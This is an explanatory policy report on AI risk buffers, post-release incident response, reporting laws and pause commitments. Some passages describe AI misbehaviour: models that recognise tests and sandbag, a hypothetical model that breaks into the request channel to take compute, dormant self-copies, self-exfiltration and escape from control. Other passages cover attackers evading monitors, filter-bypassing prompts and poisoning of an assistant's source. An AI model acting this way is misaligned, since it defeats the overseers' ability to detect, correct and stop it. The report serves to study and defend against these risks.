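CRTH(m) = Σᵢ hᵢ · ιᵢ · αᵢ

- hᵢ is the number of hours that evaluator i spent.
- ιᵢ is the evaluator's independence from the developer, above 0 and at most 1.
- αᵢ is the evaluator's access. It is 1.0 for full access to the model's internals, 0.7 for permission to fine-tune it (train it further), 0.4 for using it through an interface with raised usage limits, and 0.2 for ordinary use through that interface.

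The sum covers all evaluators. Mehta calls the access values placeholders and would also discount hours that repeat earlier tests. A low total means people know less about a model, so the model needs a larger buffer, though a high total does not prove that it is safe.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether a model keeps behaving safely under pressure. Evaluators give the model hostile requests and long tasks, then check whether it consistently refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint. Mehta gives no formula for combining these results. He also cites evidence that some models can recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could earn a high ARS and still be dangerous in use.

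### Mehta's example step by step

Mehta applies the measures to an invented "Model X", an internal research agent at a large developer. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its autonomy is about 0.70, with a plausible range from 0.55 to 0.85, because it has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot deploy code on its own. Its reach is about 0.15, with a range from 0.10 to 0.25. This is the model with about 400 users that can write into a system feeding the company's products. The central estimate is

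3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

Mehta uses the upper end of each range instead, so that a developer that reveals little faces stricter requirements:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵

The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X falls into it on the cautious estimate but not on the central one.

Mehta blames partial disclosure, and the only gap he mentions is in what the developer revealed about the model's tools. But full disclosure about the tools might not change the result, because the cautious estimate would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵ if autonomy were known to be exactly 0.70. If reach were known to be exactly 0.15, the estimate would drop to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ and Model X would leave the top tier. A developer that wanted lighter requirements should therefore first document which systems its model can affect.

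For testing, Model X has the following record.

| Evaluator | Hours (h) | Independence (ι) | Access (α) | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own red team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| An outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The top tier requires at least 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. With its current access, the national institute would need another 1,030 hours to close the gap. With full access, its first 80 hours would count in full and it would need only 364 more. This gives the developer a reason to open its model to independent testers. But the developer could also close the gap with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, and the model would then pass without further outside scrutiny. A separate minimum for independent testing would prevent that.

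Model X has an ARS of 0.62, below the required 0.75, because it refuses harmful requests reliably in simple tests but less reliably during long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. Because all three results are unfavourable, the developer would have to restrict the model's network access and stop it from writing to the product system until an independent audit. The developer could not give the model more users or tools, and would have to arrange an independent evaluation before anyone reconsidered the model's tier.

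### Large developers and capability surges

Basel III sets stricter requirements for banks whose failure would threaten the financial system. Mehta proposes the same for "Systemically Important AI Institutions", developers whose failure would have wide consequences because of their models' capabilities, their share of computing power or the number of other systems that depend on them. Their buffers would grow with the size of the whole company, regardless of any one model's score, while small projects would face few requirements. He would also include major computing providers, which makes sense if a shared cloud provider is one of the main links between developers.

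Such a list is open to political pressure. US regulators tightened their process for designating important financial firms in 2023, then proposed in 2026 to reverse part of that change. The closest existing AI rule is in the EU's AI Act, which designates some general-purpose models as posing systemic risk.

Mehta would also raise buffers across the industry when capabilities advance unusually fast. Bank regulators treat a gap between the credit-to-GDP ratio and its usual level as a sign of a boom. Mehta would instead use a Capability Surge Index, based on how fast the combined ECAR of the most important developers is rising. The index would also draw on scores in standard tests of AI agents and on whether models have crossed preset danger thresholds. ECAR does not register a general rise in autonomy, and these extra signals could partly make up for that.

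The government office would decide how to set the buffers, but it would have to respond publicly to the index. The index would cover the previous few weeks to few quarters, since AI changes faster than credit. Even over so short a period, it could miss a sudden jump, so a model that crossed a danger threshold would face tighter controls immediately.

In calmer periods the extra requirements would ease. Mehta argues that rules which visibly relax are more likely to survive changes of government, and that gradual adjustment gives developers less reason to rush past a fixed threshold or hide their progress. But existing models remain just as capable when progress slows. Banking regulators can release a buffer when losses arrive so that banks can use the capital, whereas easing an AI developer's testing requirements gives it no comparable protection. The basic buffer would still apply, and the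 proposal depends on setting it high enough.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Nobody has tested Mehta's proposal. His paper contains no experiments, and all the thresholds in its example are illustrative. He suggests a voluntary trial in the United States because neither of the two government agencies he has in mind can enforce the rules or require developers to report incidents.

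He raises several objections himself. A bank's balance sheet has to add up, so auditors can check one entry against another, but nothing similar constrains a developer's estimate of its model's autonomy. Creditors constantly adjust what they charge a bank to borrow, which gives regulators a second measure of its risk. Sarin and Summers could also compare banks' capital ratios with their share prices. No market prices the risk that a model will escape control. AI also has no lender of last resort if the buffers fail.

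Mehta replies that he borrows the function of the bank rules, not their exact form. Regulators also rely on imperfect estimates of bank risk, and a developer that has to produce even a rough number must document its assumptions and submit them to outside review. He has no substitute for a market price, but his proposal would require developers to publish their computing use, safety results and number of incidents so that competitors and the public could scrutinise them.

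Mehta considers gaming the most important problem. Banks have used favourable assumptions in their own models to make their assets look safer. The latest Basel rules limit this by setting a floor for risk-weighted assets at 72.5 percent of the figure from a standard method. If that method gives $100 billion and a bank's own model gives $60 billion, the bank must use at least $72.5 billion. Mehta proposes standard tables for autonomy and reach, publication of both the developer's figure and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for serious misreporting. These remedies suit ECAR better than ARS, because a developer could train a model to do well on a known set of safety tests, and an auditor who repeated the tests would get the same high score.

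Mehta also considers that ratios and tiers might give false assurance, because they would look rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking. He answers that trials would show whether the measures are wrong. They would simulate events such as a theft by an insider or a surge in capabilities at several developers, and measure how quickly people assess a report, how long an intruder stays in the system, whether developers adopt the recommended fixes and how well they disclose the problem. The results would help to improve the reporting system, but they would not show whether models with a higher ECAR do more damage when they fail. For that, regulators would need to compare scores with the harm from actual incidents, as bank supervisors can compare capital ratios with past losses.

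## Limiting the damage of an AI failure

Even a developer that tests a model thoroughly will miss some dangers, because they appear only after release. Users may combine the model with other software in a way nobody tested, or the developer may raise a usage limit and make a harmful application practical for the first time. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out how a developer could respond. It adapts the cycle that security teams use against cyber attacks: prepare, watch for trouble, act on it, then restore service and learn from the incident.

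### From the first effect to the return of service

In one hypothetical case, a language model with internet access has been on sale for a week when a user asks one copy of it to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, that copy breaks into the channel that carries customers' requests to other copies and replaces some of the requests with its own. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15 percent of requests get answers unrelated to what the customer asked. An hour later, about 30 percent do.

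To **detect** a failure, a developer can scan requests and answers automatically, keep testing the model after release, and take reports from customers, outside researchers and the press. In the example, customers can mark an answer as unsatisfactory, and the system cuts off most customers when these marks reach 3 percent. But people see only a tenth of the stray answers, because the rest go to software. If the 3 percent limit applies to all answers, customers can mark at most 1.5 percent when 15 percent are stray. The cut-off would come at about 3 a.m., when the share of stray answers had doubled to 30 percent.

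During **triage**, the analysts on duty work out whether an alert is a real incident, an approved activity such as a security test, or a false alarm, and then rank real incidents by the harm they could do. They need good logs and help from people who know how customers use the model. Too many false alarms slow them down and lead them to ignore alerts, and a patient attacker can space out actions so that no single one looks suspicious. In the example, the analysts notice that all the stray requests concern biology, learn from a few customers that the requests were not theirs, and conclude by 5 a.m. that someone has broken in.

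**Restriction** requires either a person with the authority to order it or an automatic rule. In the example, the automatic cut-off exempts a small group of essential customers. They keep getting stray answers, so the analysts want to shut the model down completely. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, but the team's playbook lets the team leader order the shutdown alone. Some companies give this kind of authority to many employees. Toyota lets any worker on a production line stop it, and Amazon lets customer support staff pull a faulty product from sale. Automatic measures are faster, but a threshold set too low causes needless outages. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering answers, and a high one for shutdown.

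**Repair** means finding the cause and removing it, which may involve retraining the model and checking that the change has not created new faults. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that if restrictions are lifted before the cause is removed, the danger returns at nearly its old size. He separates accidents from cases where an AI system works against its operators. In an accident, such as many AI agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow, cutting the connections stops the process. Automatic circuit breakers that people can quickly reset, like the halts on stock exchanges, suit such cases. A hostile system might leave dormant copies of itself on other machines, so its operators would have to keep each restriction until they had verified that the threat was gone. Hostile cases at the catastrophic scale he considers are still hypothetical.

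**Return to service** is the one step where haste can do more harm than delay. O'Brien and colleagues want outside testers to confirm a repair, and they want developers to meet a very high bar before bringing back a model capable of catastrophic failure. Customers will press for a quick return, especially if their contracts guarantee a minimum uptime, so developers should write emergency exceptions into those contracts. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them. In the example, the developer keeps the model offline and does not replace it with an earlier version until it knows whether that version could do the same thing.

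### How much an hour is worth

A simple model shows how much speed matters when damage feeds on itself. Suppose that damage doubles every d hours. If L0 is the damage at the first effect and T is the number of hours until someone stops the failure, the total is

L = L0·2^(T/d)

If the doubling time d is six hours, a 72-hour response allows twelve doublings, and damage reaches 4,096 times the initial damage L0. A 48-hour response allows eight doublings, and damage reaches 256 times L0, so responding a day sooner reduces the damage sixteenfold. If damage doubled only once a day, responding a day sooner would halve it.

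T includes the time it takes to notice a problem and to respond to it. In *SoK*, a review of research on AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) count the time to validate an alert, interpret it, escalate it, approve a response, carry it out and confirm that it worked. They object that researchers mostly measure how accurately or quickly a detector works. A fast detector is little help if operators cannot tell what its alerts mean or what to do about them.

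Suppose the 72 hours consist of 48 for detection, 6 for triage, 12 waiting for a decision and 6 carrying it out. Halving the last step saves 3 hours and reduces the damage by 29 percent. Letting the night shift decide saves 12 hours and reduces the damage by 75 percent. Halving the detection time saves 24 hours and reduces it by about 94 percent. Saving an hour reduces the damage by the same proportion at any step, so a company should start with the hours that cost the least to save, for example by setting a rule about who may decide, which costs very little.

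The formula fails when the damage is immediate. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. A team that needs two hours to meet cannot contain such a loss, so only limits already in place would help.

The formula also fails when damage reaches a ceiling. If an attack runs out of vulnerable computers when damage reaches 200 times L0, damage stops growing after about 46 hours at the same doubling time. Cutting T from 72 to 48 hours then prevents no damage, while cutting it to 24 hours limits damage to 16 times L0. Growth usually slows before the ceiling, so the formula overstates damage in the later stages.

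Some damage continues after T. If a user has obtained the design of a dangerous pathogen from a model and passed it on, closing the user's account won't recover the design, though the developer can still prevent other users from getting the same answer. The formula's estimate is also very sensitive to d. With T at 48 hours, raising d from six hours to eight lowers the estimate from 256 times L0 to 64 times L0. The formula is therefore better for comparing response plans than for predicting losses.

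### What a developer can restrict, and what it costs customers

O'Brien and colleagues call restrictions on a released model "deployment corrections" and sort them into five classes, which developers can combine. The table also includes rolling back to an earlier model, which they discuss mainly as a fallback for customers.

| Measure | What the developer does | Cost to dependent customers |
|---|---|---|
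| Restricting users | Blocks suspects, or admits only approved customers | Innocent customers lose access if the developer cannot tell them from suspects |
| Limiting frequency | Caps the number of requests, users or applications | Busy services slow down or stop |
| Restricting capabilities | Filters answers, shortens the text the model can handle at once, or limits its autonomy | Long requests fail, filters block some harmless work, and automated tasks stop |
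| Restricting uses | Bans high-stakes applications, or cuts the model's access to other software | Operators of essential services need a replacement, and connected tools stop working |
| Rolling back | Replaces the model with an earlier one | Applications may work less well, and the earlier model may have the same flaw |
| Withdrawing the model | Ends all access, and in extreme cases deletes the model | Every application built on the model fails unless it has a substitute |

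The narrower measures leave most customers unaffected, but a developer can use them only if it knows who its customers are and what they do. This is hard to know when people reach the model through another company's application. Anthropic faced a similar problem in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

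The suspension lasted 19 days, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026). Service came back in stages. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 first, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on July 1, before the major cloud platforms. McCann told businesses to expect new safeguards and changed terms of access, so their recovery also included checking that their applications still worked.

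*The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, by the law firm Steptoe, concludes that nobody should let critical work depend on a single model. Fable 5 was withdrawn only three days after its launch, so customers had had little time to build on it. Withdrawals have been easiest at that stage. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. A model that hospitals or power companies had relied on for a year would be much harder to withdraw, and in some industries a sudden loss of service could lead to deaths.

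A developer can also lose customers by withdrawing an AI system, as it can by delaying a release for tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could pool the cost of withdrawals, as shipowners pool large losses in mutual insurance clubs. Such a club would need rules to stop members from benefiting without contributing.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

All of these measures depend on the developer, or a partner bound by contract, controlling the computers that run the model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, users can keep private copies and remove the filters, and the developer can no longer block a user, cap requests or switch the model off. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. *From Crisis to Control*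 (Neilon, 2024) describes the developer's options for such models as "minimal or non-existent". Theft of the weights has the same effect, so protecting them also protects the developer's ability to respond to a failure.

Cloud companies could limit the damage from a dangerous model by identifying customers who are running it and cutting them off. This could help because running a large model for many users takes a lot of computing power, most of which is in these companies' data centres. It would not affect people who run the model on their own machines, and a cloud company may not know what its customers are running.

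An open model can also make a closed one harder to contain. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, users employ a leaked model to write requests that get past the filters of a more capable closed model. The closed model's developer considers limiting access to approved customers, but withdraws the model from everyone because it fears that attackers would break into those customers' accounts.

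Any limit on open release would reduce its benefits. Outside researchers can examine an open model closely, and an organisation with its own copy keeps it if the developer withdraws the model or goes out of business. O'Brien and colleagues recommend looking for other kinds of access that give researchers some of the same benefits while leaving the developer in control.

### Keeping services running without the model

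A developer can restrict what its model does next, but organisations already affected by a failure must limit the harm themselves, sometimes before they know that AI is involved.

Thapa and colleagues describe a plausible case in an electricity company. Staff diagnose faults with an AI assistant supplied by another firm. An attacker tampers with one of the assistant's information sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks normal but is unsafe. A tired operator under time pressure accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, so switching off the assistant does not end the problem. The company has to find and isolate every tool that relied on the bad source, go back to a version it trusts, and run the grid by other means in the meantime. If the contract does not settle who may disable the assistant, the company and the supplier may lose time arguing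 about it.

The company can make this easier beforehand by limiting what the assistant can do. If the assistant can read data but cannot operate equipment, there is less to undo. Requiring a person to approve each important action also helps, though in this case a person did approve the action. Thapa and colleagues therefore also want operators to see where a recommendation came from, how uncertain it is and what they could do instead.

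A fallback can be an earlier model, ordinary software or people working by hand. Manual work is the most independent of these, but it is possible only if enough staff still know how to do it. Gruetzemacher describes a slow loss of control in which organisations depend on AI for years while their employees' skills fade. An exercise in which staff run the service for a day without AI would reveal such a loss of skills, and Thapa and colleagues list these exercises among the priorities for infrastructure operators. O'Brien and colleagues think that for a few uses, such as a decision to launch nuclear weapons, limiting AI's involvement from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

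Fallbacks also affect how quickly others can act. Gruetzemacher wants a compromised circuit breaker to disconnect the AI system by default. That is safe for a chatbot, but a water company that cannot run without its AI system would have to stop supplying water. Infrastructure operators tolerate few false alarms for the same reason. If the company can run its pumps by hand, disconnection does much less harm, and whoever has to order it will hesitate less. A good fallback therefore shortens T in the formula, even though it doesn't help detect the failure.

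Gruetzemacher applies the same reasoning to the most extreme measures, such as shutting down networks or power supplies to stop an AI system that has escaped human control. Such shutdowns could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He recommends investing in reserves of food and medicine and in backup power, partly so that governments could order a shutdown if they had to. He considers this investment politically easier than slowing AI development, but does not estimate its cost.

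Restoring service also takes preparation. *AI Sandbox* (2026), a technical report on a shared platform for AI projects, contains a fairly complete plan. Staff grade incidents on four levels and are on call day and night for the most serious. They can isolate one project without closing the whole platform, revoke its access keys and roll back its software. They restore data only from clean backups and check that nobody has altered the files. They review the incident within 10 working days, and they rehearse data breaches and model misuse twice a year. Much of this is standard computer security, which works for an AI platform when the problem is in accounts, files or software. A flaw in what a model has learned is harder to fix, because every backup of the model may contain it.

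### Playbooks and exercises in 2026

Few organisations seem to have plans for that kind of flaw. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, describes current responses to AI incidents as "fragmented and sometimes improvised". Existing procedures cover data leaks but mostly don't cover stolen models, tampering with a model or harmful behaviour by the model itself. Organisations lack clear ways to detect these incidents, trace their source or repair the damage.

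Gekker and colleagues want separate playbooks for three roles. The company that provides a model may have to cut off access, stop customers from training it further or go back to a version known to be safe. A business that uses the model may have to disable its own application and contact the provider. An organisation under attack from someone else's AI needs help detecting the attack, finding out who is responsible and dealing with the police and regulators. It is in the weakest position of the three because it may have no contract with the provider and may not know which model is involved.

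The experts ranked playbooks third for cost-effectiveness but not among the ten most important priorities, which suggests that they saw playbooks as a cheap improvement, less important than measures such as deterring foreign governments from stealing models. Several of the agenda's authors work for companies that sell security testing or tools for monitoring AI agents, and they disclose that some of its recommendations could bring those companies business. The ones they name mostly concern testing, auditing and oversight of agents, so the conflict matters less for playbooks.

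Researchers have also published less on response than on attack and defence. Thapa and colleagues sorted 226 sources by topic, counting some under more than one. They placed 157 under new capabilities for attack and defence, and only 35 under organisations' capacity to respond. They caution that the counts measure what people have published, not how often each problem occurs.

Neilon found in 2024 that the published policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked detailed plans for incidents after release. In 2025 Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's policy, since replaced, half marks for its incident procedures. Anthropic had promised to run exercises and to develop procedures for pausing training, for security incidents involving its model weights and for severe jailbreaks, but it did not describe the steps or mention sharing information with outsiders.

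Sharing information could help AI developers detect failures sooner. Gekker and colleagues report that when one organisation discovers a failure, the others often don't learn of it until it happens to them. They propose a body like those through which banks and energy companies exchange warnings. Competing developers worry that sharing could break antitrust law, expose them to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets, so such a body would need legal protection and strict rules on who sees what.

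Exercises could show whether a plan works before an incident occurs. Gekker and colleagues suggest that providers and users rehearse their response to a stolen model or a compromised training process together, since delays are likely at the handover between them. Thapa and colleagues propose that tests of AI systems in infrastructure measure the time to containment and check whether the fallback starts safely. A company that timed its exercises this way would know which part of T to shorten first.

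## Who is free to act when containment fails

Unlike a rehearsal, a real emergency shutdown loses money, because someone has to cut off paying customers or stop a training run that has taken months. That person needs the authority to do so. AI developers have this authority over their own models, but they also have strong reasons not to use it. Governments have fewer such reasons, but most of the laws they have passed so far entitle them to be told about an incident without giving them the power to end it.

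### What stopping costs a developer

A developer can halt training or withdraw a model without a licence or vote. The company's leaders usually make the decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The people who can stop a model are therefore also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position.

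A developer that withdraws a model loses sales immediately, and it loses more if customers have come to depend on the model. Halting training doesn't cut off customers, but it gives rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. Either way, the developer is certain to lose something and can't be sure of the benefit. Even if the decision prevents harm, critics can claim that no harm would have occurred anyway.

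At the 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) that eight of them had not published the safety frameworks they also promised. Without a published limit, outsiders cannot tell when such a company should stop.

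### How Anthropic changed its pledge to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause training. Its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy tied safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. According to a passage reprinted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

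Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It explains why in the introduction to a July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The old policy aimed to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever other companies did, but the public is exposed to the combined risk from all developers. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

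The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that the model would not significantly help anyone cause a catastrophe, including a malicious employee or a team backed by a leading state. Its own plan is to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test the model's behaviour systematically and produce an externally reviewed risk report. Anthropic could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument. It promises to keep to the stricter standard only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

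The research organisation GovAI had a "rather negative" first reaction to the change, but its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reports that the change did not lower any existing safeguard. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's safeguards when they work better and cost about the same. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar promises. The policy director of METR, which evaluates AI models, feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no single step seems large enough to justify stopping.

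Nobody outside Anthropic could have enforced the old pledge, so the company gave up no legal obligation, but stopping at the limit is no longer the default. Training past the limit used to require a change in the published policy, and now someone who wants to stop has to win the argument for stopping. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, which is crude but hard to argue with under pressure.

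The case against pausing alone also depends on who is ahead. A developer with a year's lead could stop for three months and still lead, but one level with its rivals would fall behind. If every developer waits for the others to stop, none will, even when all would prefer a joint pause. Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some training in 2026, so a company can stop without having pledged to. Without a pledge, though, it decides for itself when the danger is great enough.

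### The case for committing to a response in advance

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers should disclose, before a failure happens, how they would respond to it. Their safety frameworks state when they would tighten safeguards, but not how they would work with cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments after a failure. For example, current frameworks have no clear trigger for a model copying itself to outside computers without becoming more capable. If that happened, the people involved would have to agree during the emergency on how serious it was.

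Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans in a standard form. Each plan would specify what would prompt the organisation to act, what it would do, and which people and money it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two companies each expecting the other to warn hospitals. Outsiders could read the scenarios, but the plans could stay confidential.

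The registry draws on arrangements in other fields. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain outbreaks by fixed deadlines, so other countries do not have to guess what is happening. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear events, which saves officials from negotiating over terms in a crisis. These arrangements developed over decades of experience with real accidents. Mengesha thinks AI is changing too fast, and its failures could be too severe, for governments to learn the same way.

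An invented example shows how a published plan could change a decision. Two developers must each decide whether to pause. If both pause, each gains 10. If only one pauses, it loses 5 and the other gains 6. If neither pauses, both get 0. A developer that thinks its rival will pause with probability p expects

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

from pausing and 6p from carrying on. Pausing is better when p is above 5/9, or about 56 percent. A developer that puts p at 40 percent will carry on, although both companies would be better off if both paused. If the rival's plan convinces it that p is 70 percent, it will pause.

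A plan alone would not help if the company that carried on gained 12 instead of 6. Each developer would do better to carry on no matter what its rival did, and only a penalty or reward could change that. Mengesha proposes both. A company might post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met, and a company with good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts. The registry's value therefore depends on which of these payoffs developers face, which nobody has measured.

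Developers have reasons to keep their triggers vague. A precise trigger limits their later choices and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators and competitors. If it goes off too easily, people stop trusting it, and if it goes off too late, the harm has already grown. Developers also pay for the preparation, while most of the benefit goes to others. Mengesha also cites experiments in which people could pay into a common fund to prevent a shared disaster. When they did not know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed. Published plans would reduce uncertainty about what others will do, but they would not remove uncertainty about the danger itself, which was the kind present in those experiments.

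Mengesha concedes that companies might file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and that the authority might mistake a full registry for readiness. Regular exercises would expose some of these empty plans. The proposal has not been tested, but it could start small, with a few scenarios, willing participants and a body to review the plans. Members of even a partial registry would know more about one another than they do now.

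### Who has to be told about an incident

Three laws require frontier developers to report serious incidents to a government. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and a code of practice sets detailed deadlines. The code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must show compliance with the Act another way. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. The table combines the account by Zhang and colleagues with the terms of the laws.

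| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| European Union | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| California | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
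| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours | The state, which is setting up an office for this in its Department of Financial Services |

If a model's failure cut off a hospital's power and endangered patients, the developer would have to report it to California within one day, to the EU within two and to New York within three. California's shortest deadline applies when lives are in danger, while the EU's depends on the kind of harm. A developer that operates in all three places may have to file three reports on one event while its staff are still trying to stop it.

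These deadlines are too long for failures whose damage doubles every few hours, and the time taken to discover the problem adds to the delay. A report can still be useful in a slower failure, or as a warning to other developers with the same weakness. The EU's code lets a developer report without admitting wrongdoing, which removes one reason to wait for legal advice before reporting.

A state official who receives a report may not be able to do much with it. The California and New York laws rely mainly on disclosure and fines, which reach $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Neither law creates an emergency procedure for taking a model out of service. Federal law places no general duty on developers to report incidents. Mehta notes that the White House revoked its 2023 executive order on AI safety and that the government's AI testing centre has since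 turned towards standards and innovation. He proposes a system, which doesn't currently exist, in which groups of experts with prepared playbooks would receive reports and pass extreme cases to the National Security Council.

### Who can order a developer to stop

The European Commission has the clearest power to act. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and request that the developer reduce a serious risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

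These powers mainly suit a supervisor who has time to gather evidence, so they work better against a model that is dangerous for months than one that does its damage in a day. The Act requires the Commission to evaluate a model before demanding measures against a systemic risk, and the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting any measure. In the meantime, a company that expects to win the argument can keep selling the model. Withdrawing the model from the European market would also leave it running elsewhere, including on the developer's own computers in California.

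In June 2026, a US government order on foreign nationals led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, which showed that the government could force a model out of service, at least indirectly. The order did not settle whether the government could make a developer stop training, or withdraw a model for reasons unrelated to who uses it.

Later that year the administration chose a voluntary agreement. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is not legally binding, so although an auditor may find a problem sooner than the company would have, the company still decides whether to stop.

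Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). If an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other, the channel could help officials establish that the attack was an accident before they retaliated. It gives neither government any power over the other's developers. As of early October 2026, the two governments had not needed to use it in a public emergency.

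Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on August 28 as chair of the Financial Stability Board (Vasques, 2026). In a passage printed by The National (2026), he wrote that many jurisdictions "do not have the protocols in place" to oversee how companies build and release the most advanced models. He added that this increased the risks for the financial sector and beyond, and that those risks would not stop at national borders.

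Bailey's most immediate worry was that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and cost of cyber attacks, according to the summary published with the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He asked countries to make the safe release and deployment of frontier AI a priority, and asked financial firms to make sure they and their main technology suppliers could recover from an attack. The request to firms concerns containment, and they can act on it now. The request to governments is harder to meet because many would first need new laws. The Board coordinates national authorities and promotes policies, so it can recommend a protocol but cannot order a developer to follow one.

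### Fitting AI into China's emergency system

China has a general system for emergencies that could include AI. Its Emergency Response Law sets out four phases: officials prepare for emergencies and try to prevent them, watch for early signs, respond when one happens, and rebuild afterwards. They have followed these phases in natural disasters, severe accidents and epidemics. In February 2025, the government's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

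Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese regulators require safety frameworks like those of Western developers. Developers would have to test for catastrophic risks and decide beforehand which safeguards each dangerous capability calls for. In the monitoring phase, developers would repeat the tests and watch for suspicious requests, while computing providers would look for models copying themselves without permission. In the response phase, a developer would repair the fault, suspend public and staff access to the model, and report to regulators. Computing providers could cut off the hardware that a runaway model needed. Afterwards, investigators would look for causes without assigning blame, and staff would rehearse the incident in exercises.

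This plan has the advantage of using an emergency system that already exists. Local officials know its phases, and the law already defines responsibilities. But most of the proposal concerns prevention and monitoring, and Zhang and colleagues compare it to fire-resistant building codes. Developers and computing providers would carry out most of the response measures, and the proposal is less specific about how the state would overrule a company that disagreed.

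Chinese regulators have considerable power before a model is released. Providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment. Regulators can also move quickly after release, at least within the state. When companies and local governments began using an AI agent called OpenClaw in early 2026, central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns. China's computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. The restrictions show that regulators are willing to act, but they are weaker evidence that regulators could handle a catastrophe, because stopping a model that is spreading by itself is much harder than telling state bodies not to use a tool.

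### Three classes of loss of control

Gruetzemacher starts with an AI system that is already out of control, the situation the Chinese proposal covers in least detail. He uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which covers cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Response plans make sense only where recovery is possible. Preparation could make recovery possible in some of the other cases, for example by ensuring that people can always switch off power stations by hand.

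He sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | What responders restrict | Harm from the response itself |
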